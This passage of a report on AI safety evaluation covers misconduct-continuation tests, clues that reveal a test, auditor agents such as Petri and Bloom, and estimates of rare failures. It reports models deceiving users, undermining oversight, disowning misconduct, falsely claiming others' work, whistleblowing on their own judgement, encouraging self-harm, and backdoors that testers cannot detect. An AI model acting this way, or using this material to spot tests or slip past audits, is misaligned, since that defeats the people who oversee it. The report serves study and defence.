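However, the 88% figure has no control, which would require transcripts in which Opus 4.5 really had committed serious misconduct. Researchers can't easily obtain those, so nobody knows how often the model would disown such actions if they were its own. A model that denies all wrongdoing would score 100% on this measure without recognising anything. The 0% false positive rate on trivial preferences doesn't rule this out, since few models have a reason to disown a liking for indie games.

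Another experiment gives some reason to doubt that good behaviour in these tests depends on noticing the insertion. Wang and colleagues repeated the preference test with 331 questions about ethics and about traits such as seeking power. With inserted reasoning, Opus 4.5's resistance rose from 49% to 87%, but its balanced accuracy at detection fell from 67% to 53%, close to chance. When it objected openly, it usually treated the text as a leading question or as its own mistake. The experiment used short questions rather than long agent runs, so the result may not apply to the transcripts of misconduct.

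### Hidden tags and claimed successes

The researchers also tested whether six models could recognise their own work among harmless transcripts. On programming tasks from SWE-bench, Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 80% with one wording of the question and 52% with another that told it to reason first. On ordinary chats, its accuracy was close to chance with every wording. GPT-5.2 did better on the chats than on the programming tasks. If the models had a general ability to recognise their own work, the results should not have varied so much.

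Some of the apparent recognition came from the test software. Inspect, the program that ran the tests, had added tags to messages from GPT-5.2 when it reloaded them from a file. The tags were hidden in Inspect's transcript viewer but visible to the tested model, and Opus 4.5 sometimes cited them as evidence that the messages weren't its own. Removing the tags changed Opus 4.5's attribution rate on chats by 24 percentage points. On programming tasks, the rate moved 8.5 points in the opposite direction, but that could be chance because each group had only 47 transcripts.

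GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also more likely to claim a programming transcript as their own if the repair had worked. Gemini claimed a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added, "I remember the whole thinking process." Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly all the programming transcripts, including most of its own successes. If models tend to claim good work and disown bad work, they will disown misconduct whoever committed it, which also affects how the 88% should be interpreted.

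To remove such differences, Wang and colleagues gave 14 models the same public conversations, in which one assistant turn was either the original or a replacement. Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80. The original turns didn't come from the tested models, so this measures whether a model can spot a turn that doesn't fit, not whether it recognises its own writing. When the researchers just asked the models to continue, the models almost never mentioned the replaced turn, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did.

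This is mildly reassuring for replays of ordinary conversations, although a model can change its behaviour without saying why. The small prefix mismatch in OpenAI's forecasts is reassuring too, since any large effect of reading another model's replies should have appeared there.

### Making the test harder to recognise

The most effective remedy so far is to start from real conversations, which removes the exam-style wording and invented emergencies that reveal a test. But real conversations seldom contain the dangerous situations that evaluators most want to examine, and an agent could still notice that a simulated tool returned something odd.

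Evaluators can also use histories that the tested model produced itself. If it never reaches the required state, they can insert text that imitates its style. When Wang and colleagues showed the writer of the inserted text five genuine replies from the tested model, Opus 4.5's detection rates fell from 34% to 6%, from 35% to 0% and from 9% to 0%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate for inserted reasoning fell from 89% to 4%. Resistance fell less than detection. The researchers tried this only on trivial preferences, using the question that doesn't allow reasoning, so a model might still detect the imitations if it could reason first. Imitating the style also can't remove clues in the content, such as misconduct the model would never have begun.

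Removing artefacts requires comparing exactly what the model receives in a test with what it would receive in real use. The hidden tags appeared only in the raw requests, so nobody could have found them by reading the transcripts in the viewer. This comparison is worth doing for every test, but evaluators can remove only the differences they find. A model could still react to a clue that no evaluator has thought of, as Volkswagen's software reacted to the steering wheel.

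Because some clues will remain, evaluators should measure recognition alongside every result. In a misalignment-continuation test, they should ask the model about the history after it replies, using several wordings, and ask the same questions about histories it did write. They should report how often the model detects an inserted history separately from how often it resists continuing the misaligned behaviour. They can then compare its behaviour in runs where it detected the insertion and runs where it didn't.

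That comparison has its own weakness, because the model will tend to detect the least realistic transcripts, and those may also differ from the others in other ways. A better experiment would use minimal pairs, such as the same transcript with and without the hidden tags.

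## Choosing each probe from the model's earlier answers

An evaluator who doesn't suspect that fishing trips matter won't ask about them, however carefully she removes the clues that give a test away. Adaptive probing, in which each new input depends on the model's earlier answers, can sometimes lead her to questions she wouldn't have thought of. Suppose a tester asks the clinic's chatbot for the maximum daily dose of a painkiller and gets the right answer. She objects that her sister's doctor gave a different figure, and the chatbot starts to hedge. She now has a reason to keep pressing, whereas a tester working from a list written in advance would have moved on to the next question.

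### Picking questions and writing them

In its older sense, adaptive testing means a computerised exam that picks each question from a fixed bank based on the candidate's earlier answers, with a harder question after a right answer and an easier one after a wrong answer. Such an exam needs fewer questions because it avoids those that are far too easy or too hard, which reveal little about the candidate's ability. In the Rasch model described earlier, a question that the candidate has a probability p of answering correctly contributes p(1 − p) to the precision of the ability estimate. If the contributions add up to I, the standard error is about 1/√I. A question with a 50% chance of success contributes 0.25, and one with a 95% chance contributes 0.0475. So 100 questions of the first kind give a standard error of about 0.2, and it would take about 526 of the second kind to match that.

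However, this method still takes every question from a bank that existed before the test began, so a lookup table with answers to the whole bank would get full marks whatever order the questions came in.

Writing new inputs in response to the model's answers lets researchers cover questions that nobody has asked before, including ones that only make sense as a reply to what the model just wrote. Doing this by hand is slow, so researchers usually give the job to another language model, called the auditor.

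### A loop that writes harder questions

Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively evaluating models with task elicitation*, describe such a loop in detail. It starts from an ordinary fixed test:

1. The tested model answers the fixed questions, and the researchers save its answers and written reasoning.
2. The auditor reads a selection of these, marked right or wrong, and writes a hypothesis about the model's weaknesses. One might be that it mishandles contract clauses with several exceptions.
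3. The auditor writes a new question to test the hypothesis.
4. A separate judge model checks that the question is correct, hard enough and on the right subject. A program also discards it if it is too similar to earlier questions.
5. The tested model answers, and the auditor revises its hypothesis in the light of the result.

The auditor wrote much harder legal questions when it knew which of the model's answers were wrong, and harder ones still when it could read the model's reasoning. It kept improving as the researchers gave it more examples, up to about 16 to 32. The judge rejected 40% to 70% of the proposed questions, depending on the subject, and the similarity check removed another 20% to 50%.

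One of the six subjects was forecasting, where Brown and colleagues checked whether a model's probabilities were consistent with each other. If a model assigns event A a 50% chance, and B a 40% chance if A happens, it should assign a 20% chance to both happening. If it assigns 35% instead, their formula gives an inconsistency score of about 0.26. Models' inconsistency scores were about twice as high on the auditor's questions as on the original fixed set. This was partly by design, because the researchers had shown the auditor the ten examples with the least consistent answers. The scores also depended on the auditor. GPT-4o scored 0.33 on questions from Llama 3.1 70B and 0.62 on questions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger auditor.

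Whether three probabilities fit together can be checked with arithmetic, but in other subjects the result depends on the judge. The researchers tuned the judge's instructions on questions to which they had deliberately added small errors. They also asked 20 people to check 20 questions about common misconceptions. The majority agreed with the judge on all 20, although any two people agreed with each other only 71% of the time on average. This check was small and covered only one subject.

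One of the published sample questions asks what shape a raindrop has as it falls. The options include "like a hamburger bun" and "different shapes". Large drops flatten into a bun shape, but small ones stay round, so both answers are defensible. A model that chose the one not marked correct would still be scored as failing.

A judge's mistakes do more damage in a search than in a fixed test. Suppose a model fails on 1% of questions, and the judge wrongly marks 1% of its good answers as failures. About half of the recorded failures are then false. If the auditor learns from them, it will write more questions like the ones that confused the judge, so someone should read the recorded failures before anyone acts on them.

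### Auditors that hold conversations

Petri, the auditing tool mentioned earlier, applies the same idea to whole conversations. A researcher begins with a seed instruction, a short description of what to test (Anthropic, *Petri*, 2025). The auditor model writes the user's messages and invents the tools and their results. For example, it might play a hospital administrator and leave a file showing that the managers plan to shut down any system that recommends expensive treatments. If an approach fails, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try another. Afterwards, a judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on 36 scales, such as deceiving the user. The researcher then reads the worst cases and rewrites the seed instructions.

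In the first published run, Anthropic used 111 seed instructions on 14 models. Five models each served as both auditor and judge, which gave 555 transcripts and 2,775 sets of scores per tested model. The auditors drew out deception, cooperation with misuse and attempts to undermine oversight. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did best overall, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 deceived users most. All of these models have since had successors. Anthropic has used the tool in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, along with new measures to make the tests harder for models to recognise.

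A case study on whistleblowing shows how a search can lead to a proper experiment. Some models, working as agents inside invented companies, told outsiders about what they took to be wrongdoing. After reading transcripts from Claude Sonnet 3.7, the researchers listed four conditions that might matter and varied them one at a time across several models. Three made a substantial difference: how independently the model was working, whether the company's leaders were involved, and whether there was any wrongdoing. Even without wrongdoing, models sometimes reported a company, as when it dumped clean water into the sea. The fourth condition, dramatic hints such as a note that the regulator must not find out, affected only Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1. If the researchers had stopped after reading the transcripts, they might have wrongly concluded that such hints matter for models in general.

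The auditor can also create the behaviour it is looking for. The whistleblowing test was supposed to show whether a model would act on its own, but the auditor sometimes asked leading questions such as "Are there any authorities that should know?", which test whether the model follows a suggestion. Early auditors either gave up after one refusal or kept pressing until the model complied. Anthropic improved this by rewriting the auditor's instructions, but calls the balance between the two imperfect.

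Anthropic checked the judges by comparing their scores with one another and by having each judge score the same transcripts twice. The correlation between a judge's first and second scores was typically between 0.75 and 0.85. GPT-5 seemed to be lenient towards OpenAI's models, and o4-mini rated everything as less misaligned than the other judges did. These comparisons measure consistency, so they could miss a mistake that all five judges share. Anthropic recommends that users read a sample of transcripts themselves.

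In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) describe a companion tool of the same name that tests one behaviour at a time. The researcher names a behaviour, and the tool generates many scenarios and measures how often and how severely the behaviour appears. They released results for four behaviours on 16 models. They report that Bloom's scores correlated strongly with labels they had given some transcripts by hand, and reliably separated ordinary models from ones that researchers had made misaligned on purpose. These are better checks than comparing judges with one another. But Bloom measures how often a behaviour appears in scenarios that an auditor invented, which may be nothing like the mix of requests a deployed model receives.

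Invented scenarios also look artificial. When Anthropic compared Petri's messages with real ones, the word "curious" was 233 times as common in Petri's. One way to avoid this is to combine auditing with replay. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) starts from a real coding session and has the auditor write several more turns. The history is as realistic as in a replay, but the auditor can still react to what the new model does.

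### Training a model to search

The auditors in Petri and Bloom are general-purpose models that follow instructions. Researchers can also use reinforcement learning to train a model specifically to find inputs that produce a given behaviour. The model tries many inputs, and training makes the successful kinds more likely. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, 2025) reports an 85% success rate at making a model state falsehoods. The training ran in rounds, each rewarding kinds of prompt that earlier rounds had missed.

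This works badly for rare behaviours. If a model does something once in 10,000 replies, nearly every attempt fails and the training has too few successes to learn from. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, addresses this with what it calls a propensity bound, a lower limit on how strongly the tested model tends towards the behaviour. In her talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Schwettmann explains that the lab calculates this limit using replies from a second model, the proposal model. Even when no attempt succeeds, the limit shows which inputs come closer to producing the behaviour.

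A standard argument shows how such a limit can work. Let p(y) be the probability that the tested model gives reply y to some input, and let q(y) be the same for a proposal model that writes only bad replies. The tested model's chance of giving a bad reply is at least the average of p(y)/q(y) over replies drawn from the proposal model. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so

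ln P(bad reply) ≥ average of ln(p(y)/q(y))

Suppose the tested model has only two possible bad replies, with probabilities of 0.01% and 0.03%, so the true chance of a bad reply is 0.04%. A proposal model that writes each reply half of the time gives a lower limit of about 0.035%, and testers don't have to wait for the tested model to produce either one.

3Blue1Brown's *Transluce*, a profile of the lab on a mathematics education site, lists Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models among those searched. The search found previously unknown behaviours, including models encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-looking messages. In an example from Schwettmann, an anxious and depressed user was talking to a Qwen model.

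In this kind of search, a model judges conversations against a written rubric, which another Transluce tool produces from a rough description of the behaviour. Schwettmann points out that people disagree even about what counts as flattery, so experts in sensitive fields can review the rubric. Their review would catch a bad definition, but the model can misread a conversation even when the definition is good.

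### Fixed, offline and online tests compared

*Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares searches against fixed tests on the same models. It sorts the methods by how much information each uses from the tested model. A fixed method uses inputs written without any information from that model. An offline method trains an auditor on the model's replies to a stock of existing messages. An online method trains the auditor on the model's replies to the auditor's own messages.

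Two of their tasks involved ordinary conversation. In one, a model has answered a factual question correctly, and the test is whether it gives up the answer when the user objects. The fixed version came from 73 conversations in MT-Bench-101, a benchmark released in February 2024. In the other, a user mentions a preference, such as a dietary restriction, and the test is whether the model later ignores it. For this the researchers picked 20 conversations from a benchmark called MultiChallenge. These are the average shares of test conversations in which the model failed, over five models from Mistral, Meta and Alibaba:

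| Method | Gives up a correct answer | Ignores a stated preference |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | 4% | 25% |
| Auditor without training | 2% | 8% |
| Offline auditor | 10% | 0% |
| Online auditor, one message | 42% | 15% |
| Online auditor, two messages | 39% | 19% |

On the first task, the fixed benchmark found no failures in three of the five models, while an online auditor got each of those three to give up correct answers at least 35% of the time. In one conversation, Qwen3-8B correctly said that Novak Djokovic won the men's singles at the 2021 Australian Open. It kept this answer when the auditor said that three sources disagreed, so a benchmark with one objection per question would have recorded a pass. The auditor then claimed that the official website named Alexander Zverev, and the model apologised and invented a score for Zverev's victory.

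On the second task, the fixed benchmark found more failures on average than either online auditor, although according to the paper's summary fixed tests "find few or even no failure cases". The benchmark did better on the three smaller models, with failure rates of 35% to 40%, but worse on the two larger ones, where it found 5% and the two-message auditor found 13% and 16%. The 5% figure represents a single failure in only 20 conversations.

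The methods used different numbers of queries, or messages sent to the tested model. The online auditors used a few thousand. The offline auditor learned from 140,000 WildChat conversations for each tested model, which Huang and colleagues estimated was 10 to 100 times the data that online training needed. Running the fixed benchmark takes only one pass through its conversations. The results therefore support the claim that online searching uses queries far more efficiently than offline training. They don't show what a team could have found by writing a few thousand new fixed questions.

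The researchers also trained the online auditor for the first task on the same 73 conversations they scored it on. A held-out set would have shown how much of its success carries over to new questions. Another experiment gives a partial answer. An auditor trained on just one of the conversations still succeeded on about 30% of the full set on average, although this varied a lot with the choice of conversation. So the auditors had found a general weakness. But they tended to settle on a single pattern, typically a user who insists that the model has just said something wrong, which gave them a high success rate and little coverage.

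Security research has produced similar evidence. Nasr and colleagues (2025) found that systems that looked robust against fixed sets of attacks often failed against attackers who adapted.

### Why a hit rate isn't a failure rate

The 42% in the table is the success rate of an auditor that had practised thousands of times on the model, not the share of correct answers that these models give up when users object. A hit shows that a behaviour is possible under the conditions of that conversation. How often it happens in use also depends on how often such conversations occur, which the search doesn't measure.

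Searches often discard even the success rate of their own probes. *AuditBench* (2026) tests agents that look for hidden behaviours in models, and some of these agents can consult Petri transcripts. Petri produces about 318 transcripts for each model, but the agent gets only the 50 scored as most worrying or bizarre. This is a sensible way to find leads, but anyone who treated the 50 as a representative sample of the model's behaviour would badly overestimate how often it misbehaves.

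Choosing where to look based on earlier answers also inflates the failure rates that a search reports. Suppose an auditor tries 200 kinds of request, with 20 probes of each, and the model's true failure rate is 5% for every kind. The worst-looking kind will usually show four or five failures, or 20% or 25%, by chance. This is the same as the earlier coin-flipping problem, with kinds of request in place of models. Statisticians call it circular analysis when someone uses the same data to arrive at a conclusion and to confirm it. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues took explicit measures against this when they studied how 12 features of a model's surroundings affect unsanctioned behaviour.

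Comparing models is harder than with a fixed test, because every model gets a different conversation. Small changes to the auditor can also change the scores a lot. *BLOOM-WILT* ran Bloom on the small model Qwen3.5-4B to see how strongly it would encourage self-harm. The judge's average rating was 24% of the maximum with one conversation per scenario. It rose to 51% when the researchers held several conversations per scenario and kept the worst, and to 66% when the auditor used the same amount of computing to revise its approach between conversations. The complete method, which goes further, changed the safety ranking of the four models tested. In *ANCHOR* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 scores 13 for harm and risk under Petri and 82 under another auditing setup.

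The length of the conversations can also affect the result. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used Petri to compare ways of filtering a model's training data. One filtering method reduced worrying behaviour in audits of up to 30 turns but showed no reduction in audits of up to 10. The paper suggests, without testing it, that short conversations rarely build up enough pressure. Longer conversations aren't always better, though. When Huang and colleagues let their auditor write three messages to a Mistral model instead of one, the auditor's success rate fell.

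Researchers can make a comparison fairer by giving every model the same seed instructions, auditor and number of turns. Sometimes they also restrict what the auditor can do. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) stopped Petri from going back and trying again, so that each audit produced a single conversation, which is simpler to measure.

An auditor can also save the questions the model failed and put them to every model as a new fixed test. Brown and colleagues found that questions written to make a strong model fail were usually hard for weaker ones too. But such a test is unfair to the model the auditor was probing. Suppose two models each fail 10% of questions, with no overlap. On a test of the first model's failures, the first model would score 0% and the second 100%.

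A search that finds nothing may only show that the auditor was weak. Researchers can measure an auditor's strength by training a fault into a model and having the auditor look for it. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent working alone identified the planted fault in 13% of attempts, partly because it fixated on its first hypotheses. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. A different agent, told which behaviour to test for, distinguished models that had it from models that didn't in 88% of runs, and most of its errors involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. These rates may not hold for faults that nobody planted. *AuditBench*, which covers 14 planted behaviours in 56 models, found that success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour in.

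### From a hit to sixty failures per 100,000

Schwettmann acknowledges that searches like Transluce's don't measure how likely the situations they find are in the real world, and says that this needs to be measured separately, with real user data or realistic simulated users. An evaluator can therefore search for failures first, then use fresh samples to measure how often they happen.

Suppose the company that makes the clinic's chatbot supplies many clinics. Its auditor discovers that the chatbot will withdraw a correct dose if the patient says that another source disagrees, and the auditor's own messages achieve this 40% of the time. The company then takes these steps:

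1. It writes a definition of the failing kind of request that someone can apply without seeing the chatbot's next reply, such as "the patient disputes a dose that the chatbot has stated correctly".
2. It draws 80,000 recent requests at random and finds that 400 fit the definition, which is 0.5% of traffic.
3. It replays those 400 conversations, none of which played any part in the search, and has the new replies judged. The chatbot wrongly gives way in 48 of them, or 12%.
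4. It multiplies the two rates. 0.005 × 0.12 = 0.0006, or 60 failures per 100,000 requests.

Using the auditor's 40% instead of the fresh 12% would have given 200 per 100,000, more than three times as many. Real patients presumably argue less skilfully than a practised auditor.

With 48 failures, the 95% interval runs from about 43 to 77 per 100,000. Replaying all 80,000 conversations would not have narrowed the interval, because the other 79,600 can't contain a failure of this kind. The search saved the company nearly all the work of generating and judging replies, but the company still has to sort the 80,000 requests.

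Concentrating on the failing kind also makes the judge's mistakes less serious. Suppose the judge catches every real failure but wrongly flags 2% of good replies. The true failure rate among the 400 conversations would then be about 10% rather than 12%, and the estimate would fall from 60 to 51 per 100,000. If the company had instead run the same judge on all its traffic, it would have had about 2,000 false alarms per 100,000 requests, far more than the number of real failures.

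If the mix of requests changes, as it did when the clinic opened a maternity ward, the company can update the 0.5% with little effort by sorting a new sample. If it retrains the chatbot to hold its position, it has to measure the 12% again on conversations that it didn't use for training.

The 60 also covers only this one kind of request. If the auditor finds a second kind that makes up 0.1% of traffic and fails 30% of the time, it adds another 30, provided the two don't overlap. The total leaves out any kind of failure the auditor never found.

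## Bounding behaviour that no test triggered

The company that supplies the clinics has measured the failures its auditor found. It also wants to know how common failures the auditor didn't find could be. Samples in which nothing went wrong can put an upper limit on how often they occur.

If a failure has probability p in each conversation, the chance that n independent conversations contain none is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np). That chance drops to 5% when np is ln 20, or about 3. So after n conversations without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. This is 3.3% for the 90 questions discussed earlier and one in 1,000 for 3,000 conversations. An evaluator can also use this formula to plan the number of tests. A failure that happens once in 1,000 conversations takes 1,000 conversations on average to appear, but the evaluator needs about 3,000 for a 95% chance of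 seeing it at least once and about 4,600 for a 99% chance.

The rule holds only if the grader notices every failure in the conversations. If the grader catches only half, the bound doubles to 6/n.

Popular chatbots have so many users that even a low upper bound on the failure rate can allow many failures. Suppose a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations. A service with 100 million conversations a day would then have about ten such failures daily. The chance that a sample of a million conversations includes one is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10%, and Williams and colleagues list this among the limits of their method. Ruling out such a rate with 95% confidence would take 30 million conversations without a failure.

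### What OpenAI's audit could have missed

The 3/n rule works for a failure that somebody has already defined. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues also made a preregistered prediction about failures nobody had defined, namely that no new kind of misalignment would occur in real ChatGPT traffic above a certain rate. They calculated the rate as follows:

1. They took a sample of about 700,000 conversations from after the release.
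2. They assumed that their audit would find any new kind of misalignment that appeared in the sample at least 10 times.
3. They assumed that there were at most 10 new kinds. To keep the chance of missing any of them below 5%, they allowed each kind a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times.
4. A kind has that 0.5% chance if it would appear about 20 times on average. Twenty in 700,000 is 2.86 per 100,000.

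If a perfect grader checked the same sample for a single known failure and found none, the bound would be 0.43 per 100,000. The audit found no new kind of misalignment, as predicted.

The result depends most on the assumption that the audit misses nothing that appears 10 times. If it missed a fifth of new kinds of behaviour however often they occurred, even a very common kind would have a 20% chance of being missed, and a larger sample wouldn't help. The only direct evidence of how well the audit detects new behaviour is the calculator-hacking case described earlier. Deception is harder to spot, because recognising it often depends on the model's written reasoning. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly, leave out important steps or learn to hide their intentions.

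The threshold is also high for a service of this size. At 100 million conversations a day, 2.86 per 100,000 is nearly 2,900 cases a day, and several kinds of failure could each occur at just under that rate. GPT-5.2 produced extremist content in 0.8 of every 100,000 replies. A new kind of failure that rare would appear five or six times in the sample, too few to expect the audit to find it even if it worked perfectly.

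### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

These bounds count each reply only as a pass or a failure, so they ignore how likely each query was to get an unsafe reply. A query that got a safe reply may still have a small chance of getting an unsafe one, and that chance is much higher for some queries than for others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the riskiest queries in a test to forecast how risky the worst query will be in a much larger set.

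They measure each test query's probability p of producing the unwanted behaviour and take the ten highest. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that, for many distributions, −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The researchers fit this pattern to the ten queries and extend it. In the invented example below, the first two rows come from a test of 1,000 queries and the others are forecasts:

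| Riskiest query in | −ln p | Chance of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% |

Each step multiplies −ln p by two thirds. No query in the test had more than about a 1% chance of producing the behaviour, but the forecast is that one in 100,000 queries will have at least a 13% chance.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000, for two Claude models from 2024 and the base models behind them. The forecasts were wrong by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the transformed probabilities of all the test queries, was wrong by a factor of 250. The new method's forecasts were within a factor of ten 72%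 of the time, so some of the misses must have been very large. Its forecasts were too low, and so falsely reassuring, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

In these tests, p was the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which software can calculate without drawing any replies. So p leaves out the many other ways a model could word the same instructions. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers drew 100 or more replies to each query and checked them for a telltale keyword. Forecasts for the worst query were off by an average factor of only 1.5. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether at least one query would produce the keyword in more than half of its replies.

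The method assumes that people will send the same sorts of queries after release as the evaluator used in the test, but attackers who learn from their failures will send different ones. The researchers forecast for at most about a thousand times as many queries as they had tested, whereas large services handle billions. They argue that reaching billions would take only slightly more extrapolation, but in another experiment their forecasts tended to be too high, and more so at longer range. The method also can't forecast some failures at all. If only one odd phrase triggers a behaviour, the ten riskiest queries without that phrase may show no sign of it.

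### Sampling from an unsafe copy

Drawing enough replies to measure a small probability takes a lot of compute. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) began by sampling directly. They gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without tricks to get round the models' refusals. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

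These figures are accurate only if the judge model makes very few mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply to 63% of the requests, even if every reply were safe.

The cheaper method uses an altered copy of the model. The researchers calculate how the model's internal activations differ on average between safe and unsafe examples, then add that difference to the activations while the copy writes. This makes harmful replies much more common. They draw k replies from the copy and estimate the original model's failure rate as

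(1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

where h(x) is 1 if reply x is harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the probability that the original model would write x, and q(x) is the probability that the copy would. The weights do the same job as those in the example of the pharmacist's phone number. Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful reply once in 10,000 draws and the copy gives it half the time. Each appearance then counts as 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002 of a failure. In 500 draws the copy gives the reply about 250 times, which adds up to 0.05 failures, or one per 10,000 draws.

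Angell and colleagues report that sampling from an altered copy of the model matched the estimates from sampling the original directly, with a tenth to a twentieth of the replies. But the comparison excluded requests with no observed failures, and 10,000 draws have a 37% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 replies. Nothing directly checks their smallest estimates, which go down to five in a trillion. The method can also greatly underestimate the failure rate if the altered copy seldom fails in the way the original does.

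By these estimates, slightly rewording a question can greatly change how likely a model is to answer it. Phi-4, one of the five models, had less than a one in a million chance of answering a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance of answering the riskiest of 25 rewordings. A very low failure rate on one test item is therefore weak evidence about other ways of asking the same thing.

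They also estimated the risk for 30% of the rewordings and used those estimates to predict the worst cases in the other 70%, with good results. However, they appear to have split the rewordings at random, so nearly every original request would have had versions in both groups. Because of these near-duplicates, a problem described earlier, the test doesn't show how well the predictions would work for new requests.

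The method needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most leading models. The experiments covered single replies from models that don't reason before answering. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend the method to reasoning and longer conversations, but they haven't tried this.

### Estimating a failure without finding one

In that work, the request is fixed and the unusual reply is rare. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the reverse case, in which a model always gives the same reply to the same input and only rare inputs cause the failure. They used tiny models with one, two or four layers, and counted it as a failure when a particular token was the model's top choice after a random string, such as a row of hexadecimal digits or a jumble of Spanish words.

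They ran each model on about 4.3 billion strings to find the true probabilities and chose tokens that came up between once in 100,000 and once in a billion times. Each estimation method then had a budget of 65,536 runs, in which random sampling would almost never find such a token. They compared two approaches:

- **Importance sampling** searches for inputs that make the token likely, then weights the results as Angell and colleagues do.
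- **Activation extrapolation** studies the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs. One version splits each set of activations into two parts, treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part. The number of combinations is the square of the number of samples, so 65,536 samples would give 4.3 billion.

Importance sampling and extrapolation both beat random sampling, and importance sampling was usually more accurate. But importance sampling requires finding an input that causes the failure, which may be as hard as finding one by any other means. Extrapolation can produce an estimate without such an input, so it is the more interesting approach for failures that no test has triggered.

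Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, criticise Wu and Hilton's comparison for adjusting every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Wu and Hilton did this because importance sampling often found no triggering input and returned an estimate of zero, which the scoring formula couldn't handle. Parulekar and Liu also found that treating the two parts as independent tends to overestimate the probability of rare events.

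Their own method reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. An event with a probability of one in 100 million, for example, could be eight successive steps, each with a probability of one in ten. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method did better than the recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the recombination method could do better because it tends to overestimate. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release might reasonably prefer it for that reason.

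These models are very small, and a single token is much easier to define than deception. The results show that it is possible in principle to estimate how likely a failure is without an example of it, but they don't yet provide a usable bound for a leading model. Research continues in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, both from September 2026.

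### Two chatbots with the same test results

All these methods need the failure to leave some trace that an evaluator can measure. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how wrong an evaluator can be when there is none. He compares a safe model with one that behaves identically except on certain triggering inputs. The result uses four quantities:

- m is the number of tests.
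- ε is the share of test inputs that trigger the bad behaviour.
- δ is the share of inputs that trigger it in real use.
- L is the difference in average harm between triggering inputs and others, on a scale from 0 to 1.

For a passive evaluator, who draws test inputs at random, Srivastava proves that the estimate of harm in real use will be wrong for at least one of the two models by an average of at least

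(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m

Suppose the clinic is considering two chatbots that differ only on questions about medicines in pregnancy, which one always gets right and the other always gets wrong. It tests them on 90 messages drawn from last year's, of which one in 1,000 was such a question. It then opens its maternity ward, where such questions make up one in five messages. With m = 90, ε = 0.001, δ = 0.2 and L = 1, the bound is 0.05 × 0.914, or 4.6 percentage points.

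As calculated earlier, there is a 91% chance that the sample contains no such question. In that case the two chatbots get the same results, even though one will fail 20% of the time and the other never will. The clinic could guess 10% for both and be off by 10 points each time, so the formula is cautious. With 3,000 messages, the bound falls to 0.25 points because the sample would very probably include some of the relevant questions.

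To make adaptive probing useless, Srivastava scatters the triggers over all possible inputs with a random-looking function, so that no answer gives a hint about where the next trigger might be. Each probe then has probability ε of hitting one, however cleverly the evaluator chooses it, and m probes have at most an mε chance of finding any. The bound on the average error becomes

(εL/4) × (1 − mε)

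With the same numbers, this is only 0.02 percentage points. Triggers scattered in this way are, on average, as rare in real use as in tests, so δ doesn't appear in the formula. The evaluator may well miss the bad behaviour, but users will also rarely encounter it.

Cryptography can make triggers common in use but hard to find in testing. In another of Srivastava's constructions, whoever runs the deployed system uses a secret key to make every input a trigger, while an evaluator without the key has practically no chance of producing one. This assumes, as much of cryptography does, that certain mathematical functions are hard to reverse. It also assumes that the evaluator can't run the model's internal check on inputs of her choice. The construction builds on work from 2022 by Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues, who showed that someone who trains a model can plant behaviour that a secret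 key activates and that testers without the key can't feasibly detect.

Srivastava's paper is a single-author preprint, and other researchers may not have checked all of it. The passive bound uses a standard statistical argument and depends mainly on the assumption that the two models behave identically on every input that isn't a trigger. He acknowledges that he built these models as worst cases and that his results don't imply that ordinary trained models are like them.

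### How close trained models come to the worst case

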